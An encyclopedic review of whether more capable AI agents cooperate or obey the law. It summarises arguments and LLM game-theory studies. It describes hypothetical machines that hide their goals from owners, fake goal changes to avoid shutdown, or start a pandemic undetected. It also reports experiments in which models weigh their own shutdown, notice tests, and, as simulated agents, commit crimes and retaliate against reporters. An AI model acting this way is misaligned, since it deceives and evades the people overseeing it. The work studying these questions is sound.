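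Ants and bees cooperate on a far larger scale than most intelligent animals, mainly because colony members are close relatives. A gene that leads a worker to help its relatives can spread through the copies they carry, even if the worker never breeds. McNally and colleagues suggest that the most cooperative species tend to have either very limited or exceptional mental abilities. They also suggest that close kinship may hinder the evolution of intelligence, because relatives who cooperate unconditionally don't need to keep track of each other. This cooperation doesn't extend to outsiders, and honeybees that would die defending their own hive also steal honey from weaker ones.

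## Whether more capable artificial agents behave better

Artificial agents are a purer test of the prudential argument than people are, because evolution gave most people some dislike of cheating, while a machine could have great ability, strange goals and no conscience. Writers disagree about whether such a machine would obey the law, and researchers have begun to measure how language models of different ability treat each other.

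### A paperclip maker under the law

In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Barnett (2024) imagines a machine that wants only to make paperclips and is about as capable as a person. Theft, fraud and violence would be poor strategies for it, because the authorities might imprison it or switch it off, which would stop it making paperclips. If the law let it own property and trade, it could buy or manufacture paperclips openly. Without legal rights, even a peaceful machine would have to hide its goals from owners who could shut it down. Barnett admits that the argument fails for a machine that values stealing for its own sake, but thinks few possible agents are like that.

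A commenter on *Consider granting AIs freedom* replied that burglars would also stop sneaking around if we gave them our money. Whatever the law permits, a competent agent that would gain by breaking it will look for ways to do so undetected. The commenter's example is a machine that could double its wealth by secretly starting a pandemic, with a 40 percent chance of getting caught. Even if the authorities took everything it had when they caught it, its expected wealth would rise by 20 percent. Bargaining might not help, because the machine could demand money not to start the pandemic and then demand more.

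Barnett answers that people with very different preferences mostly live together in peace, and that scholars blame war and crime on bad incentives and failed bargaining. The commenter thinks the main reason people rarely plan such crimes is that they badly want to fit in, a desire a machine may not have.

### Goals and intelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* is that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. If the thesis is right, a machine won't start to care about people just because it becomes more intelligent. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes a person whom a powerful paperclip-making machine is about to turn into paperclips. The person could correct a mistake in the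 machine's arithmetic, but would otherwise have to show that sparing them would lead to more paperclips.

The thesis is compatible with the prudential argument, which concerns means rather than ends. Barnett's paperclip maker, for example, obeys the law even though it wants only paperclips.

Miller and colleagues accept a weak version of the thesis, that almost any pairing of intelligence and goal is possible in some environment, but reject a strong version, that every pairing is possible in every environment. A machine would normally protect its goal, because it judges any change by the goal it has now. But it might change its goal if other agents could see the change and would treat it better as a result.

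Suppose a machine has a 10 percent chance of surviving to make 1,000 paperclips, because its programmers don't trust it. If it visibly rewrites its goals to give half its effort to their wishes, it has a 90 percent chance of surviving to make 500. The change serves its original goal, because it raises its expected output from 100 paperclips to 450. However, a machine that only pretended to change would do better still if the pretence had more than a 45 percent chance of success. Gauthier and Frank faced the same difficulty with people who can fake sincerity.

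Miller and colleagues therefore require that others can at least partly observe the machine's goals. They also expect how much a machine changes its goals to depend on its power. A machine far stronger than everyone else has no reason to change them. One that faces a few powerful agents would probably change them somewhat, and one in fierce competition with its equals might give up almost all of its original goal to survive. The new goals need not be kind, since the same reasoning could lead a machine to make its threats more credible or become better at blackmail.

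### Promises to people who can't enforce them

*AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, from the companion website to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, considers a bargain with a machine that people could still shut down. People would let it grow into a superintelligence, and in return it would promise to use part of its power for their benefit.

The essay treats human honour as an evolutionary accident. Keeping promises is useful when it protects a reputation, but natural selection couldn't easily produce people who keep only those promises, so it produced a general distaste for cheating. Training a machine is unlikely to produce the same distaste. A superintelligence would also have no practical reason to keep its word, because nobody could punish it. Human honour has often failed in similar conditions, as when Europeans broke treaties with Native American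 tribes that could no longer resist.

Even a machine that could commit itself to future behavior would struggle to prove that it had. Suppose a used car is worth $10,000 if it works and nothing if it doesn't. A buyer who pays $8,000 should be at least 80 percent sure that it works, but a dishonest seller who sees that the buyer can't tell will offer a broken one. Machines that can read each other's code, like Danielson's programs, can avoid this problem. A program called FairBot cooperates if and only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it, and any two FairBots cooperate. People can't check a machine's future decisions this way.

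If Anyone Builds It allows that weaker machines may keep their deals, so it disagrees with Barnett less than it seems to. The reply concerns a machine that people can't imprison, unlike the one in Barnett's example. The main question is how much an agent depends on others who can reward or punish it, and greater ability tends to reduce that dependence. Some dependence may not be enough to make an agent honest, since in Thompson's model a machine with rivals still takes people's goods without paying.

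### Experiments with extended reasoning

*Reasoning models* are language models trained to work through a problem in writing before they answer. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compared these models with ordinary ones from the same companies.

The public goods game was the four-player version described earlier, except that each player had to either keep or contribute all 100 points. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players either kept 100 points or gave them to the other, who received 200. The table shows how often each model cooperated in 100 single-round trials.

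| Models compared | Prisoner's dilemma, without and with reasoning | Public goods game, without and with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 | 95%, 16% | 96%, 20% |
| Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Thinking | 96%, 3% | 100%, 2% |
| DeepSeek's V3 and R1 | 3%, 0% | 23%, 0% |
| Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking off and on | 100%, 96% | 99%, 93% |

OpenAI's o1 differs from GPT-4o in more than reasoning, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of reasoning. The Claude comparison comes closer because it changes a setting on one model, and the difference was small. Li and Shirado also had GPT-4o reason in steps, and its cooperation in the public goods game fell from 96 percent to 33 percent with 15 steps. But GPT-4o wrote the lists of steps, and one ended with an instruction to ensure its self-interest. The extra steps may have changed the model's goal as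 well as how carefully it reasoned.

Defecting earns a player the most in a single round, so the results fit the idea that reasoning helps a model find that choice. Li and Shirado then had groups of four play ten rounds without telling the models how long the game would last. Groups of GPT-4o earned over five times as much as groups of o1. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than its GPT-4o partners by free-riding on them, but each additional copy of o1 lowered the group's earnings.

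In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested longer games in which players could retaliate. In each of 15 rounds, seven copies of a model received 20 tokens apiece. Each player chose between two pools. Each pool multiplied its members' contributions by 1.6 and divided the total equally among them, but only one let members reward and fine each other. A fine cost the punisher one token and the player fined three. The prompt didn't tell the models to be selfish or generous.

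| Model | Average contribution out of 20 | Share of choices to contribute 5 or less |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 30% |

Each of the four ordinary models contributed more on average than any reasoning model. Within o3-mini, however, average contributions rose with reasoning effort, although the high-effort figure comes from a single run. The high-effort players also earned the least, averaging 37 tokens a round, less than the 40 each would have had if nobody had contributed. They fined each other relatively often, which probably explains part of the loss.

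Later tests weaken the case that reasoning itself makes models selfish. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) found that Gemini models behaved broadly the same in the prisoner's dilemma at four levels of reasoning effort. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) found that three newer reasoning models, Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT 5.2, cooperated 52 to 57 percent of the time. These models responded more strongly to their partner's strategy than non-reasoning models did, which is good strategy according to the theory of repeated games.

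### Stronger models and shared resources

Greater ability seems to help more when the task is to preserve a shared resource. In the simulations of *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), only the most powerful models managed the resource sustainably, and even the best did so in fewer than 54 percent of runs. The models seemed unable to work out the long-term effects of greed. The resource lasted four months longer when they were prompted to consider what would happen if everyone acted the same way.

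By late 2026 the best models understood the problem much better but still didn't solve it. *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, in two games with hidden rules. In the river game, apples grow only if someone spends time cleaning the water. In the orchard game, picked apples regrow faster when more apples remain nearby, and the game ends when none are left. Five copies of each model made five attempts at each game. Each copy saw only its own score and couldn't talk to the others.

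Opus earned the most in both games, and its orchards lasted much longer than the other models' orchards. But every team of every model eventually stripped its orchard. Opus did best on its second attempt and then got worse, because its agents came to expect the others to eat any apples they left, even though all of them were copies of the same model and reasoned in the same way. In the river game, nearly every model left the cleaning to fewer and fewer agents. Sol and Luna cleaned less in later attempts and earned less as a result.

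Guo and colleagues also put one Opus agent in a team with four other models. In the river game, it kept cleaning when two of the others had almost stopped, and it earned far less than it had in a team of its own copies. Cleaning may still have been in its own best interest, as shovelling alone is in the snowdrift game. In the orchard game, it soon stopped leaving apples to regrow. A capable agent may therefore see the value of restraint but have no reason to practise it alone.

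More capable models do not do better on every test. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) studied groups of ten copies of the same model that could help each other without losing anything themselves. OpenAI's o3 reached 17 percent of the best possible result, while the less capable o3-mini reached 50 percent. Across eight models, the correlation between general ability and performance was 0.16, though a sample that small could easily miss a moderate relationship.

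A commons can also survive at some members' expense. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) had five agents share a fishery and vote on laws they wrote as computer code. In the harshest version, the lake eventually yielded enough fish for only four of them. Extended reasoning raised the share of runs that lasted to the end without starvation from 2.5 percent to 27.5 percent, but all 11 successful runs involved removing members from the group. When the agents instead started with a common reserve, the success rate was the same, and ten of the 11 successful groups kept all five members.

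### Ability, training and instructions

A company's newer model usually differs from its older one in training as well as ability. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) compared 25 models. A model's developer explained more of the variation in cooperation and trust than the model's size, generation or reasoning ability did. The models differed much less in how well they coordinated or competed. This suggests that developers' choices in training influence cooperation more than strategic skill does.

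Tit for tat and reputation both depend on memory, which also affected models differently. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), GPT-OSS-20B cooperated in 99 percent of prisoner's dilemma rounds when it could see one past round, but in 25 percent when it could see 80. Three other models cooperated almost all the time, regardless of how many past rounds they could see.

In *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, Perrault and Wilder (2026) tried to find out why models cooperate. They told each model that it had to earn credits to pay for its upkeep and would shut down if its balance fell below zero. The model then chose between packages of tasks and credits for itself and another model. In some versions, future partners would be able to see its choices.

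Claude Fable 5.1 valued the other model's credits as highly as its own in most cases and would accept its own shutdown to keep the other running. It behaved much the same whether or not its choices were public. GPT Sol 5.6 became more generous when its choices were public, which looks like concern for its reputation, but it was no less willing to let the other model shut down in return for 100 credits. Fable behaved better, but most of its behaviour doesn't support the prudential argument, because it acted as if it cared about the other model rather than about the consequences for itself.

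Instructions can override much of this. When Perrault and Wilder told the models that they were being evaluated on their average credits, Sol and GLM 5.3 became much more selfish, and Fable began to favour its own copies over other models. *The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini and Torrielli, 2026) gave small models the goal of maximising either their own energy or everyone's. Agents with the shared goal donated energy to revive others, sometimes shutting down themselves as a result. Agents rarely chose direct sabotage, but those with the selfish goal sometimes gave self-serving advice.

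Smaller changes of wording matter too. In Rehm's experiments, one added sentence could raise the rate at which agents approved their own removal from 2.5 percent to 91 percent. The model's ability stayed the same, so a change that large makes it risky to infer a general disposition from any one result.

### Whether sanctions deter artificial agents

Barnett's argument assumes that the threat of punishment will influence a machine's choices. Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin tested this in *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026), using a simulated town where agents could punch, intimidate, steal and set fire to buildings. They based the town on Emergence World, an earlier simulation in which nothing enforced the law. There, a town of Grok 4.1 Fast agents lost all ten inhabitants within four days, while a Gemini 3 Flash town had violence but no deaths.

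Hyland-Wood and colleagues used only Grok agents and added sanctions for crimes that witnesses or a signed record could prove. In one study, a single agent committed at least 86 percent of the crimes in each run and received 54 of the 57 sanctions. After half of the sanctions, the offender committed another crime within about one game hour. Offenders also targeted the agents who had reported them.

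That doesn't show that artificial agents in general ignore punishment. The main offender's prompt had encouraged it to commit crimes, so it resembles the machine Barnett excluded, which steals for the sake of stealing. The other agents tended to commit less crime when proof was more reliable. No crimes occurred in any run where the system refused criminal actions before they took effect. Hyland-Wood and two colleagues had a stake in this result because they designed the system of rules that refused the crimes, but they registered their plans in advance and published their data.

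### From prompted games to real stakes

Whether a model takes points from other models or shares its own doesn't show whether it would steal money. It is unclear whether points motivate models at all. Multiplying every payoff in a game by the same number leaves a selfish player's best choice unchanged, yet *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) found that this changed how often models cooperated. Cooperation rates varied by more than 15 percentage points for three of the five models, and larger payoffs didn't push all the models in the same direction.

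Models are also poor substitutes for people in these games. In prisoner's dilemma studies, people typically cooperate 20 to 50 percent of the time. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) found that none of the models tested fell within that range. Each either cooperated far more than people or did not cooperate at all. People also tend to contribute less to a public good as a game goes on, but seven of 11 models ended up contributing more.

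Some models recognise that they are being tested. GLM mentioned the possibility in 19 percent of Perrault and Wilder's ordinary trials and in 46 percent of the trials in which they told it that it was being tested. Sol mentioned it in only four of 400 responses, even though some of the prompts said that it was being tested. A model may therefore notice a test without mentioning it, and may behave well because it thinks the researchers want it to. Perrault and Wilder doubt that their results would carry over to new settings, but they expect developers to build models with more stable dispositions as they give them more independence.

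Most of these games, like the laboratory games with people, give a clever agent little chance to hide what it does. A model's cooperation in them is therefore weak evidence of how it would behave if it could hide a large theft.
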